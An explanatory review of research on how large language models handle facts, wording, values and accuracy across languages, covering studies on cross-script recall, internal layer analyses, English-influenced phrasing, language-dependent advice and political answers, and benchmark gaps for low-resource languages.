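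In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) isolated the effect of script in five open reasoning models. They used ECLeKTic and *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a similar test of local knowledge in 31 languages. They controlled for the model, the source language and how well the model reads the language of the question, and found that a script shared between the question and the source language raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. Asking in the source language brought no significant further benefit. This is hard to reconcile with a separate store of facts for each language, since a model with such stores should answer a question about a German fact better in German than in French.

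The results don't fit subordinate multilingualism either. All five models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, but the script of the question still mattered. Names seem to be one reason, since a model that reads a Hindi name in Japanese characters has to identify the person before it can retrieve anything about them.

To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues began the model's English reasoning with the key name in its original spelling. Across three models, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points otherwise. For the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy on questions in a different script rose from 26.1% to 28.6% while accuracy on the rest stayed at 32.7%, which closed more than a third of the gap between the two groups. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports similar benefits from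 putting the subject's name into the prompt in a pivot language such as English.

As with GPT-3.5's Chinese questions, the test itself may cause some of this difficulty, because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script.

### Facts that a model learned only in English

Wikipedia is only a rough guide to what a model saw in training. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, controlled this more directly by training models on new material in English. Some models were trained on documents about Harry Potter, and others on information about 200 invented authors who could not have appeared in earlier training text. The researchers then tested the models on this material in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. The models improved but still did best in English.

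The scoring makes the test with invented authors less convincing, though it should have been the cleanest one. Chua and colleagues compared every answer with the wording of the correct English answer, because the models often replied in English after this training. A correct answer in French would therefore have scored badly. The Harry Potter questions were multiple choice, so they didn't have this problem, but the models were already better at them in English before the extra training.

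Chua and colleagues also put each question and its four options from MMLU, a well-known English exam, into a random mixture of the five languages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%. They call this a crosslingual knowledge barrier, since the same models translate well between these languages. But part of the drop has little to do with knowledge, because models tended to avoid an option in a different language from the others, even when it was correct. When only a wrong option was in another language, accuracy was higher than on the English original. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 77.7% after it was given five worked examples in the same format.

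Results from a different kind of training suggest that models can have facts they fail to use. Chua and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text that switched between languages and apparently contained nothing about Harry Potter. The models' scores on Harry Potter questions improved in several languages, including English. The text can't have taught them the answers, so it must have helped them use what they already knew or handle the questions. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) later rewarded models for consistent answers across 12 languages, after which the models' internal processing was less specialised by language.

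### Following a fact through the layers

To answer a question about Canada's capital, a model has to recognise Canada, work out that the question is about a capital, retrieve Ottawa and write the name in the right language. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used activation patching to test which of these steps depend on language. They copied the last token's state from an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", into a Spanish prompt about Germany's capital. Doing this at certain middle layers made the models name Germany's capital in English.

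The copied state must have carried the instruction to name a capital in English, but not yet the answer, Paris. The model could apply that instruction to a Spanish mention of Germany, so its representation of Germany was usable across languages. In EuroLLM and another multilingual model, XGLM, information about which kind of fact to retrieve became available before information about the output language. Fierro and colleagues concluded that the models recognise the subject in much the same way in every language, but that retrieving the answer depends on the language. They examined only facts that the models got right, so the experiment can't show which step fails when a model misses a fact.

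To study recall failures, Wang and colleagues tested the smallest Llama 2 in 12 languages and a small version of BLOOM in seven, using 2,619 facts. In Llama 2, the correct answer rose in the logit lens from about layer 12 of 32, both in English and in the language of the question. When the model answered incorrectly, the correct answer usually still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute these failures to the switch from shared concepts to a particular language.

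They tried to repair this switch by skipping the last layers. For each language, they used correctly answered questions to fit a formula that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one:

$$v_{i,m} \approx W v_{i,j} + b$$

For the question about Canada, this shortcut produced 渥太华 (Ottawa) instead of Toronto, so the earlier state contained enough information to write the correct Chinese name, and the last layers had lost it. Llama 2's average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%, a net reduction in errors of about one sixth. Translating the questions into English and the answers back with Google Translate gave only 53.9%, though it may also have lost points whenever the translator chose a different version of a name.

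The late layers look less important in Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*. They asked a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 about 477 facts in English and five other languages, and it answered 21.3% of the non-English questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer reached the top of the lens and then disappeared. In the other 78.3%, it never got there. Even a perfect final step would have raised accuracy only to

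$$21.3 + 0.217 \times 78.7 \approx 38.4\%$$

The two studies probably disagree mainly because they examined different errors. Wang and colleagues focused on facts the model got right in English, so the correct answer was likely to appear somewhere inside the model. Lu and colleagues counted every error, including facts the model may not have known in any language. Their figure is also larger partly because they read only the last token, and Qian and Scherrer warn that information missing there may still be present at other tokens.

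Lu and colleagues improved both steps with steering vectors. One vector, the average difference in activations between translating a word and recalling a fact, made the late layers behave more as they do during translation. When the correct English answer was already present, this vector raised the rate of correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. Another vector, taken from prompts with worked examples, strengthened the retrieval step. Together they raised accuracy by an average of 19 points. The model therefore contained many of the facts it had missed, but questions in other languages did not activate them well enough.

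*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) divides the gap more evenly. It measured how reliably eight models rated true claims above false ones, using 1,500 claims in eight languages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, English was ahead by an average of 0.046. A separate probe of the hidden states attributed 0.026 of this to information that the models represented less well in other languages. The remaining 0.021 (the figures are rounded) came from information that the models represented but used less efficiently in their answers.

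### The translation barrier

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that models often find the right answer and then fail to express it in the user's language. They tested this on translating single words, not on recalling facts. Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, translated 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages.

The researchers counted a wrong answer as a translation failure if the lens showed a correct translation in any language other than the source at an earlier layer. On average, these failures made up 50% of Aya-23's errors and 59% of Llama 3.1's. They were most common when the target was a low-resource language, reaching 91% of Llama 3.1's errors from Spanish into Marathi. When Aya-23 translated from Telugu, it usually failed at the earlier step of finding the meaning. A larger, 70-billion-parameter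 Llama 3.1 had fewer translation failures on the four language pairs the researchers checked, but still had many.

This method favours the hypothesis because it gives the earlier layers many chances to be right. They can match a correct word in any of dozens of languages, while the final layer must produce one of the listed words in one particular language. A lucky match in an earlier layer would count as a solved task.

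Bafna and colleagues also use "translation" broadly, for any step that turns an internal concept into a word of the target language. A compound model needs such a step too. English accounted for 31% of the correct intermediate words in Aya-23 and 49% in Llama 3.1, and the rest came from other languages. A failure at this step could therefore come from weak links between shared concepts and Marathi words. The step also seems to be less of a problem for a large model writing in a widely used language, judging by how well Gemini 2.0 Flash did once it had the article.

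### When the local language is better

A model that retrieved everything in English should answer questions about Chinese customs no better in Chinese than in English. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) looked for a local-language advantage in about 80 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared English with 13 other languages on general exam questions and on questions about local culture.

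A raw comparison would mix up how well a model knows the culture and how well it reads the language. The researchers therefore gave each model a separate ability score $\theta$ for each kind of question in each language, and each question a difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Ability in Chinese averaged 0.44 below ability in English on general questions, but 0.48 above it on questions about China. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 39% chance in Chinese if the question were general, and 62% if it were about China. Zhang, Fei and colleagues measure the advantage of Chinese for accessing local knowledge as the difference between the two gaps, $0.48 - (-0.44) = 0.92$.

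This advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. In many languages it was too small to outweigh the model's weaker comprehension of the language, so models still answered local questions better in English. The newest commercial models usually answered them better in the local language. *CulturALL* (2026) found a similar difference on practical tasks from many cultures. In one test, a model scored 36.4% with English translations of the prompts, about eight points lower than with the originals.

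Translation may explain part of this. The questions about local culture came from local exams, and Claude translated them into English. The general questions were translated from English into the local languages. Models therefore did better with the original wording in both cases, perhaps because translation loses details or because they had seen some of the originals in training. Native speakers removed poor translations, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found that clumsy wording can also make models miss facts they know in tests that insert names into translated templates.

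The local advantage is still evidence against the idea that models send every question through English. A fact shared across languages can be easier to recall in the language where it appeared most often in training, so the advantage doesn't require separate stores of knowledge. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall facts better when they appear more often in the training text, but that models learn some rare facts in languages other than English mainly through transfer between languages.

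If a model has stored a fact but struggles to recall it in one language, asking in another should help. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues tested this in 17 languages in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026). They found that prompting a model across several languages brought out facts that ordinary prompting missed, and that this worked better than using the same amount of computation for more attempts in the user's own language.

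## English patterns in wording, manners and opinions

The right way to end a letter, criticise a business plan or advise someone about an arranged marriage can depend on the language, unlike a fact such as the capital of Canada. A subordinate model would be expected to handle such tasks in an English way in every language, and a coordinate model to handle them differently in each. Researchers have found both patterns, sometimes in the same model.

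### Measuring whether text sounds native

The English sign-offs in GPT-3.5's Chinese cover letters were easy to spot because formal Chinese letters have a fixed ending. Most unnatural writing is harder to identify. Annotators in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) found it difficult to judge how natural single texts were. A sentence may be fine by itself and seem unnatural only when a model uses the same construction far more often than people do. Guo and colleagues therefore compared large collections of text and asked whether a group of native speakers could have produced the whole set.

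Researchers picked 3,722 topics that were among the most viewed on the English, Chinese and French Wikipedias, and had six open models describe each one in all three languages. They compared these descriptions with the Wikipedia texts, first by vocabulary and then by grammar.

For vocabulary, let $P(w)$ be the share of the human text made up by the word $w$, $Q(w)$ its share of the model's text, and $M(w)$ the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

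$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The measure is zero if people and the model use every word equally often, and largest if they have no words in common. The table gives the results as percentages. The first row compares human texts with other human texts.

| Writer | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.07 | 24.25 | 25.91 |
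| Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | 23.30 | 28.73 | 39.02 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 25.12 | 31.34 | 34.78 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 25.31 | 31.18 | 37.08 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 26.79 | 31.52 | 33.29 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 29.00 | 32.22 | 36.88 |
| Qwen1.5 (7B) | 30.36 | 38.35 | 41.00 |

On average, the models were 3.6 points above the human figure in English, 8.0 in French and 11.1 in Chinese. The true gaps are probably larger, because the human texts in the first row covered different topics from each other, while the models wrote about the same topics as the people.

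For grammar, the researchers turned each sentence into a tree that links every word to the words it depends on. Each word starts with a label for its part of speech. In "She bought a red car", "car" starts as a noun. After one round of relabelling it is a noun linked to a verb, an article and an adjective, and a second round adds what those words are linked to. The similarity $K$ of two sentences is the number of matching labels over all rounds. The divergence between people and a model is then

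$$\overline{K}_{\text{people, people}} + \overline{K}_{\text{model, model}} - 2\,\overline{K}_{\text{people, model}}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of sentences. If a model builds sentences the way people do, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Llama 3.1 had the lowest grammatical divergence of the six models in Chinese, at 10.3 compared with 2.9 for people. But a high divergence doesn't have to come from English. Suppose the average similarity is 10 between two human sentences, 10 between a human and a model sentence, and 12 between two model sentences, because the model overuses a few constructions. The divergence is 10 + 12 − 20 = 2, even though those constructions could be normal Chinese. The models' English grammar was also far from human, with scores from 13.6 to 22.2 compared with 3.5 for people. Some of what looks like English influence is therefore a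 feature of machine-written text that also appears in English.

### English constructions in Chinese sentences

To test for English influence specifically, Guo and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's Chinese with text by native writers of Chinese and English. The model's sentence structures were closer to human English than to human Chinese. The researchers also counted particular sequences of word types to show what the accent consists of. The figures are occurrences per 40,000 sequences.

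| Construction | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives joined by "and" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb ("he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

Llama 3.1's Chinese was about 55% of the way from Chinese to English usage for joined adjectives, 28% for the pronoun-auxiliary-verb pattern, which includes many passives, and 6% for the prepositions. The researchers chose these constructions because they show English influence, so the percentages don't describe Llama's Chinese as a whole. French also joins adjectives with "and" and forms passives with an auxiliary, so the counts alone don't show whether the influence comes from English or from European languages in general.

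In a school essay about a table-tennis contest, Llama 3.1 wrote 胜利者被宣布出来, "the winner was announced". The grammar is correct, but Chinese writers rarely use the phrase, because the passive is less common in Chinese and sounds too formal here.

Training a model on more Chinese text doesn't necessarily make its Chinese more natural. The two Qwen models come from a Chinese company and were probably trained on more Chinese text than the others, yet their Chinese was less natural than Llama 3.1's. Guo and colleagues don't know exactly what was in Qwen's training data, but they suspect it included a lot of text written by other models.

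When the researchers translated the Chinese instructions into English but still asked for Chinese answers, the Chinese became less natural in every model. This is some evidence against an internal pivot through English, because if the models had already been translating the instructions into English, doing it for them should have made little difference. For French, the effect varied between models.

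### Translated text in the training data

A model can also pick up an English accent from text translated by people or machines. Linguists call the typical features of translated text translationese, a term Gellerstam introduced in 1986. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that simple classifiers can reliably tell translations from native text and can also identify the source language. Developers often use translations to teach models to follow instructions, because few languages have large collections of instruction examples written by native speakers. Models trained this way develop weaker preferences for idiomatic language.

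*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applied translationese classifiers to text written by Gemini and Llama. It found some translationese in every language, but more outside English. Since the English texts had it too, the classifiers may partly be detecting machine writing.

English influence also seems to explain only a minority of linguistic errors. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux found clear English influence in 16% of the linguistic errors in French and Dutch texts by GPT-4 and two smaller models. This figure excludes phrases like "the winner was announced", which are unusual but not wrong.

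Guo and colleagues tried to reduce the English influence on models' Chinese through training. They took Chinese essays and answers by native writers, had a model translate them into English and back, and trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 to prefer the originals. On question answering, Llama 3.1's grammatical divergence fell from 12.2 to 9.4, and its score on a Chinese knowledge test stayed the same. The benefits for essays were smaller, and in one case the vocabulary became slightly less natural. Still, the experiment shows that a model's Chinese can become more natural without deliberately changing how the model represents concepts.

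### Individualist advice in seven languages

A chatbot could write flawless Hindi and still give advice that reflects American values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on topics such as arranged marriage, duty to parents and authority at work. The users came from ten countries and wrote in seven languages. All three models leaned towards individualist advice, which puts a person's own wishes ahead of those of the family or group.

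One would expect this from a model that thinks a dilemma through in English and translates its advice. But the models reacted differently when the user wrote in a native language instead of English. Claude's advice became more collectivist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's didn't change. Only GPT-5.4's result is what one would expect if a model always reasoned in English and translated. Gemini's shift is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a local language simply brings out local values, since one would expect many of those languages to make advice more collectivist.

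The shared leaning may come from a later stage of training. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that sets out the principles it should follow. Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups of people write such documents, so the resulting models may reflect those groups' cultural perspectives. If a company trained a model to give the same kind of advice everywhere, the model would express the same norms in every language, even if it kept separate knowledge for each one.

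### Questions about China in Chinese and English

The clearest evidence that answers change with the language comes from politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. They translated both answers into one language, removed the labels, and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, so the answers to questions asked in Chinese weren't just more positive in general.

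There were only 70 questions about China, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if the nine assistants always agreed, so that each question counted only once, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.753 \times 0.247}{70}} \approx 0.052$$

and 75.3% is almost five standard errors above one half.

When another model judged the answers, the share rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The larger models presumably know Chinese better, so weak Chinese doesn't explain the effect. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with questions from real users, and again with the newest models at the time of publication.

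They trace the difference to training data. In a large public collection of Chinese web text, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%.

The researchers tested whether such text could have this effect by further training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Chinese documents. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 government-scripted news articles answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did. Unscripted state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles,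 it answered that China is a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it spread to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. It also reached English. The model could use what it had learned in any language, but most easily in the language it had learned it in, much as models recall some facts best in the local language. If each language had a completely separate store, the effect would have stayed in Chinese, and if all languages used a single store equally, it would have spread evenly.

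The researchers then looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more favourably models described its government in the local language compared with English. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations. They also can't know how closely the Llama 2 experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

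Waight and colleagues used English as the comparison language partly because it serves as an internal pivot. But their results suggest that GPT-4o does not simply translate each Chinese question into English and answer it there. If it did, its answers in the two languages should be equally favourable, and they were not. The researchers also suggest that companies could remove the difference by making models translate behind the scenes, which would hardly help if the models already did so.

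### Claude's manner in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) looked for differences in everyday use by sampling 309,815 conversations in which people had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly among three versions of Claude and the 20 languages people use most with it. Claude labelled each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then combined values that tend to occur together into four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour.

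Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and more often praised the person's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

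A model that composed its feedback in English could still add polite phrases when translating it into Hindi. But challenges to assumptions and requests for evidence, which are part of the content, also changed, so at least some of the difference seems to arise before the model chooses its final words.

Different people wrote in each language, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but Hindi speakers may differ from Russian speakers in other ways. The Decoder adds that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after these controls, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. If the model labelled ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, some of the difference comes from the labelling. Anthropic tested for such biases but couldn't fully rule them out.

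### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have also given chatbots personality tests in several languages. A study in *Royal Society Open Science* used a 60-item questionnaire that measures five broad traits, including openness to new ideas and experiences. The researchers gave it to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, 30 times each, according to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026. ChatGPT-4o reportedly scored 4.74 out of 5 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese.

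Thirty repetitions show that such a gap isn't due to randomness in the answers, but it may still come from the wording of the items rather than a general difference in behaviour, because all 30 runs use the same 60 sentences. If the Chinese version of an item sounds more extreme, ChatGPT will agree with it less in every run. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also found lower openness in Chinese, and higher scores for loyalty and respect for authority. But these effects came mainly from a subset of the items and varied between models. The study describes its results as exploratory because the groups of models it compared were small and mixed.

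The results also depend on the test. *Beyond BFI* (2025) instead measured whether a model associates everyday words with comedy or tragedy. GPT-4o's results hardly differed between English and Chinese, while the pessimism score of the largest Llama 3.1 model in the comparison rose from 0.30 in English to 0.47 in Chinese. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, argue more generally that questionnaires designed for people give a misleading picture of language models.

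Reasoning style can be tested without asking a model to describe itself. PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* reports on one such test by the researchers Zhang and Lu. They asked a model how likely it was that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers as adults, and it gave higher probabilities in Chinese than in English. It was also more likely in English to accept a logical argument with an implausible conclusion. Psychologists have described similar differences between Chinese and Western people, so the model may have learned them from what people wrote in each language.

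The model may also have learned stereotypes from what people write about each other. In *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores on another questionnaire varied weakly but significantly with the language, and that translation didn't explain all of the variation. They then compared five English-speaking countries and found that GPT-4o produced a distinct personality for each, based on stereotypes. A model can therefore change its answers within English when given a hint about who it is supposed to be or to talk to. The language of a question could be such a hint.

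### How one model can show both patterns

Suppose a model's position on some question in language $\ell$ is

$$o_\ell = s + d_\ell$$

where $s$ is common to all languages and $d_\ell$ is a shift that depends on the language. Now take an invented scale of individualism on which Americans average 70 and Japanese people 40. The model scores 68 in English and 60 in Japanese. A researcher who compares the model's two answers finds that language changes its values. A researcher who compares its Japanese answer with Japanese people finds that it has American values. Both are right.

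*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's moral judgements with surveys of people in many countries. The judgements varied with the language, but they didn't preserve the moral differences between the countries.

The size of the two parts probably depends on the subject. Chinese and English texts about the Chinese government differ greatly, so the shift is large. Developers train models to give helpful advice on personal dilemmas, and much of that training may be common to all languages. A model could therefore sound much more American when discussing marriage than when discussing the Communist Party.

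Neither the common part nor the shift identifies the type of multilingualism. A large common part could come from a pivot through English, shared concepts that lie closer to English, or uniform training late in development. A large shift could come from separate knowledge for each language, shared knowledge that is easier to reach from some languages, or a guess about the user's background. Researchers could test for such a guess by varying the language and the stated country separately. If a Chinese speaker who mentions living in Toronto gets the same advice as an English speaker there, the model is responding to the country. If they get the same advice as a Chinese speaker in Beijing, the language itself matters.

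### Whether a chatbot should adapt

How a model acquires its manners is a separate question from which manners it should have. A model that worked entirely in English could still follow an instruction to be more formal in Japanese, and developers could train a model that keeps separate knowledge for each language to behave the same way in all of them.

Wording is fairly easy to settle, since hardly anyone who asks for a letter in Chinese wants it worded like an English one. Manners are harder, because politeness can affect the substance. A softer tone in Hindi may be good manners, but if it hides a flaw in the business plan, the Hindi speaker gets worse advice. Anthropic writes that it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable, and that Claude's constitution doesn't specify how its values should differ between languages.

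Language is also a poor guide to what a person believes. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may want different things, and someone who asks about Chinese politics in Chinese may live in Singapore or disagree with the government. According to the *Nature* study, the text available in a language can also reflect what a government publishes more than what its speakers think. Waight and colleagues point out that making every answer match the English one would remove only the visible symptom, because the state-controlled text would still be in the training data. In their Llama 2 experiment, such text affected the English answers too.

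## How large the reliability gap is now

Accuracy is easier to compare across languages than politeness, because most exam questions keep the same right answer in translation. In 2023, GPT-3.5 answered far fewer factual questions correctly in Chinese than in English. On translated exams, the best chatbots of late 2026 have almost closed this gap for widely written languages. Their scores are still slightly lower in low-resource languages, and those of smaller, cheaper models can be much lower.

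### Scores in fifteen languages

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers building on Claude. Anthropic tested four models on Global MMLU, which extends the MMLU exam to 42 languages, and published results for fifteen of those languages, including English. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of its own English score. Fable 5.2 is the strongest of the four, and Haiku 5.5 is the lightest.

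| Model | Eleven widely written languages | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.4–99.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.1–99.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.3–99.0 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 96.6–98.1 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The eleven languages are Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French, German, Indonesian, Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Hindi. Each of these models scores at most 2% lower in Spanish than in English. In Yoruba, Fable 5.2 scores 1.5% lower than in English, but Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower.

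Fable 5.2 did as well in Arabic and Chinese as in French, at 99.6% each, so a non-Latin script doesn't seem to hurt it on this exam. Script mattered much more for facts that only one language's Wikipedia covers, probably because exam knowledge appears in many languages and seldom depends on recognising an obscure name.

The small differences in the table are not worth ranking. Anthropic left out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked. These made up to 1.7% of the total, which is more than the whole spread in Fable 5.2's scores across the eleven widely written languages. The models ran at their highest effort setting, where they can reason at length before answering, so people who use a faster setting may see lower scores and perhaps wider gaps.

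The gap for low-resource languages was far larger a few years ago. For the system card of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to build tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. In one set of results, with about 520 questions per language, OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. If the questions had four options, guessing would score about 25%, which would mean the model was more or less guessing in Yoruba and often failing to give any usable answer in Amharic. Its Yoruba score was about a third of its English score, while Haiku 5.5's Yoruba score was 87% of its English score on a different test.

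By 2025, scores in European languages probably had little room left to improve on this kind of exam. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a version of MMLU translated by professionals. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did slightly better than the earlier o3 in eight languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in five, including French and Spanish.

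All these figures come from the companies that make the models. Outside researchers have only partly confirmed the progress. Bajpai and colleagues saw it in school mathematics but not in the recall of local facts.

### How a small drop becomes many more mistakes

A score of 87% relative to English can mean a large increase in wrong answers, which users notice more than right ones. Suppose Haiku 5.5 answers 92% of the English questions correctly. In Yoruba, it would then answer 0.87 × 92%, or 80%, correctly. Out of 100 questions, it would get 8 wrong in English and 20 wrong in Yoruba, 2.5 times as many.

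In general, if a model's accuracy in English is $E$ and its relative score in another language is $r$, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - rE}{1 - E}$$

With the same $r$ of 0.87 and an English accuracy of 80%, the factor is 1.5. A given relative loss therefore produces a larger factor the better the model is in English. For Fable 5.2 in Yoruba, an English accuracy of 95% would give a factor of about 1.3, or roughly 6.4 mistakes per 100 questions compared with 5 in English.

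An average over many languages can hide such differences completely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives a Global MMLU average of 94.0% over all 42 languages. If 37 of those languages scored 95%, the other five could average

$$\frac{42 \times 94 - 37 \times 95}{5} = 86.6\%$$

and speakers of those five would get 2.7 times as many wrong answers as everyone else. The system card also warns that output quality varies by language. Anthropic first assessed the gap between English and low-resource languages in a system card in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6.

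### Translated questions and local ones

In a translated exam like Global MMLU, every language has the same questions, so a lower score in Yoruba can't come from harder questions. It can come from bad translations, though. Suppose 3% of the questions in some language are so garbled that a model can only guess among four options. A model that is equally good in both languages and scores 95% in English would then score

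$$0.97 \times 0.95 + 0.03 \times 0.25 \approx 0.929$$

or 97.8% of its English score. Haiku 5.5 scores between 97.4% and 98.1% in the five European languages, so bad translations alone could produce a loss of that size.

But all four Claude models took the same exam. Fable 5.2 reached 99.8% in Spanish and 98.5% in Yoruba, which leaves little room for unanswerable questions in either language. Most of Haiku 5.5's loss in Yoruba therefore seems to come from the model. This isn't conclusive, because a stronger model may be better at inferring the meaning of a garbled question. It may also have memorized the English original, since MMLU has been public for years.

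Better translation can't fix a test's choice of topics. MMLU includes questions on American history and law. The Yoruba version tests whether a model can answer these questions in Yoruba, but most people in Lagos would not ask a chatbot about them. Researchers have therefore built tests such as MultiLoKo from local material. INCLUDE draws on regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

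In June 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5 on a translated exam and two with local content.

| Test | Questions | Languages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | translated | 42 | 93.2% |
| MILU | Indian cultural knowledge | 11 | 92.9% |
| INCLUDE | regional exams | 44 | 90.5% |

Mythos 5 made 40% more mistakes on INCLUDE than on Global MMLU (9.5 per 100 questions against 6.8). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local topics, because the two tests cover different languages and the INCLUDE questions may be harder for other reasons. Most local tests have no English version of the same questions, so they measure how often a model is wrong about things that people in a region have to know, but not how much better it would have done in English.

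Some differences between models are also too small to mean anything. Anthropic ran Global MMLU only once per model. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, but Anthropic later reported a score of 93.6% for Fable 5, 0.4 points higher than for Mythos 5. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is also 0.4 points.

The local questions had no English version, so Zhang, Fei and colleagues had them translated. They also used general questions, which let them separate a model's weakness in a language from the advantage that the language gives it on local topics. They could not have done this with only one kind of question.

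Scores on OpenAI's IndQA are even harder to interpret. Indian experts wrote its questions in 12 languages, on subjects such as food, literature and everyday life, and OpenAI kept those that its own strongest models tended to get wrong, so low scores are partly by design. The questions also differ between languages, so a higher score in Hindi than in Tamil may only mean that the Hindi questions were easier.

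### Health questions

In medical advice, a few more mistakes per hundred answers can do real harm. Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* reports on a study from early 2024 at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers translated more than 2,000 questions about diseases, procedures and medicines, drawn from three English collections, into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They checked whether each chatbot answer was correct, complete and appropriate.

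GPT-3.5 gave unacceptable answers 10% of the time in English, 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and about 45% in Hindi, more than four times the English rate.

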